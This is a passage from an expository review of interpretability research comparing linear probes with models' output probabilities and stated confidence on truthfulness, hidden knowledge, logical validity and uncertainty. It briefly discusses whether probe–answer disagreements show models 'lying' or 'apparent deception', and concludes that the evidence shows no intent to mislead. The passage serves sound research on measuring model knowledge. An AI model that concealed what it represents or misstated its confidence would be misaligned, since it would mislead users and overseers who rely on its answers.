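Truthfulness is a convenient trait for comparing probes with answers, because researchers can usually check which of the two was right. Early comparisons found probes slightly more accurate on average than the models' own answers. Some researchers concluded that models "lie", but averages alone can't support that conclusion, because the probe and the model may be wrong on different questions. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Dissonance* by comparing probes and answers item by item.

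### Confabulation, heterogeneity and apparent deception

For each item, Liu and colleagues plotted the probability that a probe assigned to an answer against the probability that the model assigned to it. The model's probability is an output-distribution measure, so the comparison does not include the text the model writes. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. The items were yes–no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK).

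Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model's answers into three groups. In confabulation, the model gives a wrong answer a high probability while the probe is close to undecided. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others. In apparent deception, the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. Only this last group would support describing the model as lying, and Liu and colleagues keep "deception" in quotation marks because this mismatch doesn't show any intent to mislead.

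| GPT-J accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer probabilities | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK had many cases of apparent deception, and the probe also made many errors there. The model's answers on CREAK were at chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results. A model that strongly favored answering "true" or answering "false" would produce much the same pattern.

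Combining the probe's predictions with the model's answer probabilities in a weighted average raised accuracy on SciQ by almost two points. This would not have helped if the probe had already captured everything useful in those probabilities, so the probe was missing some of what the model used to answer, which the separate accuracies don't show.

The probe also had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, while the model answered without any. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers to see how much this mattered. The fine-tuned model's answers beat a probe of the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Some of a probe's lead may therefore come from learning the task rather than from detecting hidden truth.

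### Hidden knowledge in the ranking of answers

One answer per question is a crude record of what a model has stored. The correct answer may have been a close second, or the model may accept "NYC" and reject "New York City". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks all the plausible answers to a question:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

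K is always defined for a particular score. External scores may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may also use its activations. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in the study:

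| Answer | Correct? | Answer likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. P(True) ranks five of them correctly. It ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct, and puts "Volvo" below both "BMW Group" and "BMW". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it scores every answer below 0.5, so it would reject both correct ones if used as a yes–no classifier.

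The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among the samples. Their external scores were answer likelihood, length-adjusted likelihood, and P(True). They also tried asking the models to state their confidence but dropped this after poor early results, so their external scores measure the output distribution rather than behavior.

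The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, the same relative difference as between 0.50 and 0.70. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, and nobody has explained the difference. P(True) was the best external score every time. It accounts for the small gap on Llama, where the probe was much further ahead of the two likelihood scores.

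In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This suggests that the probe learned more than to recognize answers the model was likely to give, since otherwise it would not have ranked these answers first. Learning only that was a risk because the probe's positive training examples were correct answers the model gave when always choosing the most probable next token, while its negative examples were wrong answers sampled more randomly.

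The definition is weaker in referring to "every" external score, because nobody can test them all. Gekhman and colleagues tested three, none of which was trained. A fairer comparison might also fit a small classifier to the token probabilities, using the same labeled examples as the probe.

### A correct verdict behind a bad threshold

Villuri and colleagues traced the internal verdict of the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems and found that most of it had reached the output probabilities. The model's knowledge was therefore less hidden than it appears from its answers alone.

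The problems came from 600 short proofs, covering 30 logical structures on 20 topics each. The model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), received each proof's premises twice, once with the true conclusion and once with a version altered by a single change in meaning, usually a reversed negation. It had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Because half the conclusions were valid, answering YES every time gave an accuracy of 50%. The probe's AUROC was 0.964, and the logit margin between YES and NO, which required no training, reached 0.887.

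Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, so the margins ranked them well. But the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model therefore answered YES every time, which made its answers useless for telling valid conclusions from invalid ones.

If this is the main fault, moving the threshold should fix it. Villuri and colleagues fitted only a new threshold, about 2.93, and tested it on logical structures they had not used for fitting. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and that requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

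Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations from zero and raised accuracy to about 82%. The order of the items was largely preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between margins before and after. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, close to the probe's 89.8%. These last two figures are only loosely comparable, because reasoning at length adds computation and may produce a new verdict rather than retrieve an existing one.

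The same fault appeared in other models. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. How well the margin ranked the conclusions changed much less. A researcher comparing two prompts in a behavioral evaluation could easily have mistaken this drop in accuracy for a difference in logical ability.

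### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When the answers are at chance, the AUROC of the probe and of the margin can help explain why. Villuri and colleagues name three possible explanations. In concealment, the network contains a verdict but the margin doesn't reflect it. In miscalibration, the margin reflects the verdict but nearly always falls on the same side of zero. In absence, the network contains no verdict.

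| Regime | Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

A real model can be a mixture of these cases. The 0.6-billion-parameter model is mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin suggests that a small part of the verdict is also concealed. In larger versions of the same model, the lead shrank to 0.010 (4 billion parameters) and 0.008 (8 billion), which is only just distinguishable from zero. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found little.

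Two other failures don't fit the table. When the prompt asked for an arbitrary letter, such as B for a supported conclusion and A otherwise, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no threshold can correct. The 8-billion-parameter model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses. Its accuracy was 84.8%, lower than the smaller model's 93.2%, but rose to 94.3% when it had to choose one of the two words.

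A threshold problem can't explain all hidden knowledge, though Villuri and colleagues go some way toward that view. It may well explain Liu and colleagues' CREAK results, where the answers were at chance, but it can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all of their scores leaves K unchanged. The gap they found must be either concealment or something the probe learned from its training examples.

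### Controls for plausibility and visible text

The logic probe's AUROC of 0.964 overstates how well it detects logical validity. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on activations from prompts that contained the conclusion but no premises. Validity can't be judged without the premises, but this probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. When the premises came from a different problem, the AUROC was 0.828. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone, probably because altered conclusions tend to sound less plausible.

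The probe's score without premises depended heavily on the type of alteration. It was 0.933 for negated conclusions but only 0.592 for role swaps, which keep the same words but exchange who did what. With premises, the probe scored 0.915 on role swaps. The role swaps are much better evidence that the probe detects validity, though there were only 46 of them.

This is a problem of discriminant validity. It may also affect the margin, since both scores could partly reflect how natural a conclusion sounds.

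Villuri and colleagues built a maze task to remove plausibility as a cue altogether. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position is the correct end point of some other route with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES every time.

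On routes of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, which is close to the absent regime. This is reassuring, because a method that found hidden knowledge everywhere would be uninformative. On routes of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587, which are 0.204 and 0.087 above chance. More than half of the probe's advantage over chance was missing from the output, so it seems too strong to say that the output probabilities generally contain nearly everything a probe can find.

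Comparisons are even harder when the model writes its own answers, as it does in most studies of hallucination. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions, then tried to predict which ones were correct, using either a probe or ten visible features of the text, such as length, format and completeness. Two language models judged correctness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. That model's mistakes were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without looking inside the network.

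The grading method also mattered. Villuri and colleagues counted 15.7% of answers as correct when they graded by matching keywords, but only 5.5% under the stricter judges. Keyword grades depend partly on how an answer is worded, so a probe that tracks wording can predict them. It may even predict grades on new problems, because keyword matching has the same flaw there.

Gekhman and colleagues avoid some of this by comparing answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The answers still differ in wording, such as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW", so a classifier given only the text of the question and answer would be a useful further check.

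### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

Whether probes beat output probabilities also depends on the kind of question. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They supplied the correct and incorrect answers and recorded the activations at the end of each, so their results concern supplied answers rather than ones the models generated.

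One of their datasets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on it. Cho and colleagues tested output-based measures on four of the models, including P(True) and semantic entropy, and none scored above 0.64. Activation-derived measures had no such advantage on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets, and a simple measure that compares an answer's activations with the averages for correct and incorrect answers scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, this activation-derived measure scored 0.93, while P(True) scored 0.48 in one comparison and 0.64 in another.

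A bad threshold can't explain this, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It looks like what Villuri and colleagues call concealment. If so, the model represents somewhere that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, but its output probabilities reproduce what people commonly say.

Another explanation is that the probe learned a regularity of TruthfulQA. The wrong answers in that dataset are mostly popular misconceptions, so a probe could do well by detecting popular beliefs and giving them low scores. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises the general concern that probes may pick up which beliefs are commonly held, if that correlates with truth. In TruthfulQA the correlation would be negative, and the probe would learn from the labeled examples to treat popularity as a sign of falsehood. P(True) is not trained on those examples, so it could not benefit from this pattern.

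In Cho and colleagues' controls, answer length predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.54, so length does not explain the probe's performance. The probe also scored 0.926 on paraphrases it had not trained on, so it had not memorized the wording. But paraphrasing keeps the misconception in a false answer, so the probe could still be recognizing common misconceptions.

In their steering experiment, adding the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations lowered the error rate on held-out TruthfulQA questions from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect, so the probe's direction clearly influences the answers. But a direction that steered the model away from popular beliefs would also influence them, so the same doubt remains.

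### Why truth probes transfer poorly

Other datasets can separate these explanations, because popular beliefs are usually correct on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues tested probes trained on TruthfulQA on three datasets of ordinary questions and claims (SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER) and averaged the AUROCs. They then trained new probes on several datasets at once, leaving out whichever one they used for testing.

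| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the others | Trained on several datasets, tested on a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Across the eight models tested, probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other data. Mistral's probe scored 0.394, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, as a probe for unpopular beliefs would. But the probes for most of the other models scored at or above chance, so detecting unpopular beliefs can't fully explain the results.

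Training probes on several datasets helped a lot in the five instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests), where average scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. This is decent evidence that the datasets share a signal for correctness. It fits with *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which reported that larger models represent truth more abstractly, in a way that holds across different topics and sentence structures. It doesn't settle the argument about misconceptions, because these averages come from ordinary questions, where P(True) works about as well. A more decisive test would train a probe only on ordinary questions and then apply it to TruthfulQA, since that probe would have had no opportunity to learn that popular beliefs are wrong.

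Poor transfer can mean that the trained probe is too narrow or that the activations don't separate true from false in the new material. Retraining the probe on the new material can distinguish these causes. Probes that Cho and colleagues had trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on a dataset called HaluEval, but new probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99. The activations therefore contained something that separated HaluEval's answers, though a score that high may mean the incorrect answers had some giveaway.

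In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the wording of true and false statements, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the words in the style of Yoda, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. On the original statements, Llama 3.1 8B's probes and P(True) all scored at least 0.96. All the scores fell as the text became less predictable to the model, and P(True) fell fastest.

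Negation was an exception. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that truth probes fail on negated statements, but Haller and colleagues' nonlinear probe, once retrained, did as well on negated statements as on the originals. The earlier failure was therefore probably due to the trained probe, not the model. For typos and translation, retraining did not restore the scores, which suggests that the model's own representation of the statements had degraded. The joint decline of probe scores and P(True) is modest evidence that they measure the same trait, although bad spelling could lower both by making the text hard to read.

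In the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model's nonlinear probe deteriorated most sharply, while P(True) became slightly more robust as models grew. The two measures therefore support opposite conclusions about whether larger models have more robust knowledge.

Some early truth probes were also tested on unrealistically easy statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated an influential experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, whose statements mostly came from templates. Many of the false ones were absurd, such as a claim that zebras get around by flying. With OPT-6.7b, an older open model, a probe on the best layer was 71% accurate on the template statements. On 245 statements that OPT had written itself, a probe on that same layer was only 60% accurate, while the best layer for those statements reached 64%.

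### Statements that are neither true nor false

Another way to check what a truth probe measures is to test it on statements with no truth value. For *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) invented city names, medicine names and words, then put them in otherwise ordinary sentences, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether this is true, so a probe that measures truth should not confidently classify it as true or false, however plausible it sounds.

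An ordinary probe cannot express this, because a low score might mean either that the statement is false or only that the probe found no support for it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide which labels remain credible for a new item. They counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one of "true" and "false" remained. In tests on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes still often confidently labeled invented statements true or false.

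Direct questions also failed, but differently. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad offered the three options in a prompt, models tended to overuse one of them. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. This bias resembles the misplaced threshold in the logic experiment, but nobody has shown that a simple correction would fix it here.

An alternative, sAwMIL, trains separate probes for true, false and neither, and combines the three scores into probabilities. It uses every token in the statement, whereas most truth probes use only the last. It classified statements better than the ordinary probes and transferred better to new topics. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not simple opposites, so a statement can score low on both.

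Steering along sAwMIL's "true" direction raised the probability of correct words relative to random ones, with a standardized effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction. A third probe's direction had an effect of 0.41, but the probe did poorly at classifying statements and at transferring to new topics, so a direction can evidently influence a model's output without being a good measure of truth.

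The success of sAwMIL is less conclusive than the failure of the ordinary probes, because its training included invented names and its "neither" score may largely detect unfamiliar words. Fictional statements offer a partial check, since they can be familiar without being true. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", alongside new invented ones.

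A stability test counts how many true statements a measure stops classifying as true after a change in assumptions. For the probes, the change was to relabel fictional or invented statements as true and retrain sAwMIL. For behavior, it was to put 100 such statements at the start of the prompt before asking about real facts. On city locations, invented statements in the prompt made the typical model stop accepting just over half of the true statements it had accepted before, and fictional statements made it stop accepting 27%. The retrained probes stopped classifying less than 2% of true statements as true on the same topic, and less than 8% on any topic.

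The two tests changed different things, so they don't show that a model's internal beliefs are far more stable than its answers. The 100 extra statements changed the text the model was processing, and so could change its activations, while relabeling the probe's training examples left the activations unchanged. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe, without retraining it, to the activations produced after the model has read the 100 statements. If the probe still classified the real facts as true while the model rejected them, that would be evidence of a gap between activations and answers.

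## Uncertainty: confidence signals compared on the same questions

Researchers can check a truth probe against the facts, but they have no single fact to check an uncertainty score against. "Uncertainty" can refer to at least four quantities, which can differ on the same question even when each is measured correctly.

### Four quantities called uncertainty

| Quantity | How researchers measure it |
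|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | Share of correct answers when the model answers the question many times |
| Spread across sampled answers | How much those answers differ in meaning |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is |
| Readiness to commit | Whether the model gives its answer or abstains when it has the choice |

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong date every time. Its chance of being correct is close to zero, but its answers don't vary, which most people would read as certainty. The model might state a confidence of 60% and then abstain if the prompt warns that wrong answers will be penalized. A researcher could train a probe on any of these four results, so we need to know which one supplied the labels to know what an "uncertainty probe" measures.

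Sarfati and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. They took an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events and ran it ten times on each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from its lowest value to 1.6, the share of runs that agreed with the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and average stated confidence near 50%. Temperature acts on the probabilities after the network has computed them, so the spread of answers depends partly on a setting outside the network. A correlation between a probe and that spread is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the temperature.

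### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether stated confidence is a better guide to the model's accuracy or to its later behavior. The design comes from animal experiments in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a reward or gives up. For a language model it has three steps:

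1. The model answers a multiple-choice question by writing only the option's number.
2. In a separate prompt, the model sees its answer and rates how likely it is to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Another version asks for a number from 0 to 100.
3. In a further prompt, the model sees the question and its answer again, and either commits to showing the answer to a fictitious user or abstains. The standard wording urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option.

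The first two steps include no mention of abstaining. Kumaran also recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option, which is an output-distribution measure, and used separate questions to rescale it so that it roughly matched how often the answers were correct.

The main statistic is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The gap is how well a score separates committed from abstained answers, minus how well the same score separates correct from incorrect answers on the same questions. If these values are 0.80 and 0.60, the gap is +0.20.

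Four models answered two tests without reasoning, giving eight combinations of model and test. The tests were SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions converted to multiple choice with four options, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and here covered science and mathematics.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Gap, range | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten steps | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
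| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated log-probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The row for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out one combination in which nearly every rating was 100. The largest gap was for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, where stated confidence predicted the decision well (0.80) but hardly predicted correctness (0.53).

The gap for log-probabilities was not always near zero. On SimpleQA, it was +0.14 for Gemma 3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. In four reasoning models, stated confidence again had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The contrast with log-probabilities is weaker for these models because log-probabilities were available for only seven combinations, and in four of those they predicted correctness worse than stated confidence did.

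The correlations among the three measures were also low. Ten-step confidence had a rank correlation of 0.17 to 0.39 with the log-probability. The two ways of asking for stated confidence correlated with each other at only 0.03 to 0.51, so the low correlations are partly due to stated confidence being unreliable. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the two formats correlated at 0.51. If we treat that as the reliability of stated confidence, its correlation with even a perfectly reliable log-probability could not exceed about 0.71. The observed correlation was 0.33, or about 0.46 after correcting for this unreliability. The two measures still look different, but less so than the uncorrected correlation suggests.

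### Commitment or a shared mistake

A large positive gap can appear even when stated confidence measures only the chance of being correct. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the model commits to an answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.6. Its confidence then predicts its decisions without error but predicts correctness less well, because three in ten of the answers rated 0.7 are wrong.

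Kumaran fitted a regression that predicts stated confidence from the calibrated log-probability, then tested what the residual, the part the log-probability does not explain, could predict. For the ten-step scale, the residual still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, close to the chance level of 0.5. In the reverse analysis, the part of the log-probability that stated confidence did not explain predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Controlling for the difficulty of each SimpleQA question made little difference. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to the model's readiness to commit and not to correctness.

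The size of that component varied greatly. In predicting abstentions on SimpleQA, the residual kept about 90% of stated confidence's advantage over chance for Gemma 4, but only 17% for GPT-4o.

The pattern could also arise if the model forms one flawed judgment of whether its answer is correct and uses it for both the rating and the later decision. We can write this judgment as z + e, where z is the evidence reflected in the log-probability and e is an error unrelated to correctness. The regression removes z and leaves e, which still predicts the decision because the decision used the same judgment, so a shared error about correctness would look the same as a commitment signal. If z and e are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the model commits half the time, e alone predicts the decision with an AUROC of 0.83.

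The residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in four of the eight combinations, with a low of 0.40. Kumaran reasonably takes this as evidence that the residual is not extra information about the truth. A shared mistake could also produce this result if some wrong options are especially convincing. On SimpleQA, 76% to 84% of the models' wrong answers were the one option written to resemble the correct answer.

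Stated confidence seems to have predicted whether these models would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The label "readiness to commit" is less well supported. When a second version of the experiment left out the warning about caution, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, although its answers and stated confidence were the same as before. How often a model commits depends on the instructions, so any commitment trait would have to concern which answers the model prefers to commit to.

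### The later decision in Gemma's activations

Kumaran then trained probes on the activations of two of the models. In Gemma 4, one probe predicted whether the answer was correct and another predicted whether the model would later abstain. Both used activations at the token just after the answer, from a prompt that did not mention abstaining. The correctness probe peaked at an AUROC of 0.66 and the abstention probe at 0.94. Combining both kinds of stated confidence with the log-probability predicted abstention with an AUROC of only about 0.82. In Gemma 3, the correctness probe reached 0.64 and the abstention probe 0.95.

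A score of 0.94 is less surprising than it looks because the probe was trained on the decisions themselves. The model also always chose its most probable output, so its decision depended only on the question, the options, the answer and a fixed instruction. Anything in that text that tends to lead to abstention could help the probe. As a check, Kumaran trained probes at the last word of the question, where the decision probe scored 0.68. The rest of its accuracy came from later in the prompt, but that part includes both the options and the answer, so the check cannot show that the signal arises from committing to an answer.

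The weights of the correctness and decision probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. This is due to the data as much as the network. Gemma 4 abstained after 17% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA and 14% of its right ones, so the two sets of labels were only weakly related, and we should expect the probes to have little in common.

Steering gives better evidence that the activations affect abstention. Kumaran built one direction from the difference in activations between the 100 questions with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and built another in the same way from log-probabilities. Kumaran then subtracted the part of the first direction that lay along the second, which left a component specific to stated confidence. On 200 other questions, pushing Gemma 4 toward low confidence along this component made it abstain more often. Pushing it toward high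 confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained. Steering along the component specific to log-probability also changed how often the model abstained.

At least two separable directions therefore influence the decision in Gemma 4. Kumaran did not attempt the subtraction in Gemma 3, where the original directions were too similar (cosine about 0.80) for it to be informative. Steering also does not rule out the shared-mistake explanation, because strengthening a mistaken belief that an answer is right would also make the model commit.

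### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with a probe for accuracy. They used three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it. To measure accuracy on each question, they sampled 50 answers and took the share that were correct.

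In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with this measure after binning. On individual test questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, while a second probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to make well-calibrated statements but does not put that information into words correctly.

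They also changed stated confidence directly. On mathematics problems, steering lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 45% to 18% or raised it to 86%. They then chose the steering strength for each question so that the rating would match the accuracy probe. Calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. This correction is useful, but it is limited as evidence about the model's own self-assessment. The steered ratings are well calibrated because they copy a well-calibrated probe, so they do not show that the process that normally produces a rating has access to what the probe reads.

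The steering direction came partly from instructions. To get a wide range of ratings, Miao and Ungar added notes to the prompt, such as one telling the model to assume it is probably wrong. Comparing high and low ratings within each question removes differences in difficulty, so the direction may largely reflect whether the model was told to sound cautious or sure.

### What a cosine can show

It is tempting to read a cosine near zero as a correlation near zero, but they are different quantities. For probes with weights w_a and w_b, the cosine is

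cos = w_a·w_b / (|w_a| × |w_b|)

and the correlation between their scores across questions is

r = w_aᵀΣw_b / √(w_aᵀΣw_a × w_bᵀΣw_b)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It describes how much each entry of the activation vector varies from question to question, and how the entries vary together. The cosine and the correlation are guaranteed to match only if all entries vary equally and independently.

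Two invented cases show how far apart they can be. The activation vector has just two entries, which vary independently.

| Weights of the two probes | Variances of the two entries | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 9 and 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 1 and 9 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the top row, the two probes' weights are perpendicular, but most of the variation comes from the first entry, which both probes count in the same way, so their scores rise and fall together. Variation in real activations is also very uneven. Miao and Ungar reduced vectors with thousands of entries to 200 dimensions and kept more than 96% of the variance.

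The cosine of 0.04 between the accuracy and confidence probes is also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B's vectors have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.04 is close to what unrelated directions would give. But two probes for the same trait can also have a low cosine, because many different sets of weights may predict the labels about equally well. The natural benchmark is the cosine between two accuracy probes trained on separate halves of the questions. The 0.04 would be informative if that benchmark were 0.9, but would mean little if it were 0.1.

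The result also depends on how the directions are calculated. In the same Qwen model, Miao and Ungar calculated difference-of-means directions for accuracy and stated confidence, which had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. Unlike a difference of means, fitted weights play down activation entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

A cosine shows how steering along one direction affects the other score. Adding αv to the activations changes the accuracy probe's score by α(w_a·v), which is zero when v is perpendicular to w_a. A researcher can then change stated confidence without changing the accuracy score at that layer, although the two may still become linked in later layers.

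Because a single pair of directions could miss a relationship, Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each trait and compared the two sets. Directions for one trait explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets of scores was between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers and reached 0.40. Removing all ten accuracy directions barely affected how well a probe could predict stated confidence. These results are much better evidence than the cosine, and they suggest that the traits are mostly separate but weakly related. The most useful number for a multitrait-multimethod matrix would be the correlation between the two probes' scores on new questions.

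### Rating and solving in one prompt

In a third prompt, Miao and Ungar asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. With this prompt, the cosine between the difference-of-means directions was negative at every layer and reached −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the activity of solving a hard problem gets mistaken for confidence.

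That explanation does not fit the procedure well. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar say they always took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The instructions differed, so the result may reflect how the model represents a request for two tasks.

A negative cosine also doesn't establish that the model states more confidence on problems it fails. The correlation between its ratings and its accuracy under the joint prompt tests that directly. Results from forecasting suggest that reasoning need not disturb stated confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer with its reasoning section left empty, its average confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the confidence it stated after reasoning. The model and task were different, but this result is evidence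 against treating contamination as a general rule.

### Four signals in one conversation

The comparisons so far used one answer and one set of scores per question. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) continued the same questions into a second turn, where the user asks again, agrees, or disputes the answer. After each turn, Tran recorded stated confidence, answer likelihood, P(True), and the score of a frozen probe trained only on first-turn answers to predict correctness.

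The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 trivia questions, of which it answered 59.5% correctly at first. The table gives the average change in each signal from the first turn to the second.

| User's second message | New accuracy | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
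| Disputes it and offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Disputes it and offers the correct answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Stated confidence fell every time, even when accuracy rose by 25 points. Likelihood rose every time, perhaps because text repeated from earlier in the conversation is easy to predict. P(True) changed substantially only when the user offered a wrong answer.

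The signals' ranking as predictors of correctness also changed after the user suggested a wrong answer. On the first turn, likelihood, P(True) and the probe (tested on questions it had not trained on) each had an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. After the suggestion, P(True) stayed at 0.86, stated confidence rose to 0.73, and likelihood and the probe dropped to 0.63 and 0.65. A researcher who tested only the first turn might have concluded that likelihood, P(True) and the probe were interchangeable.

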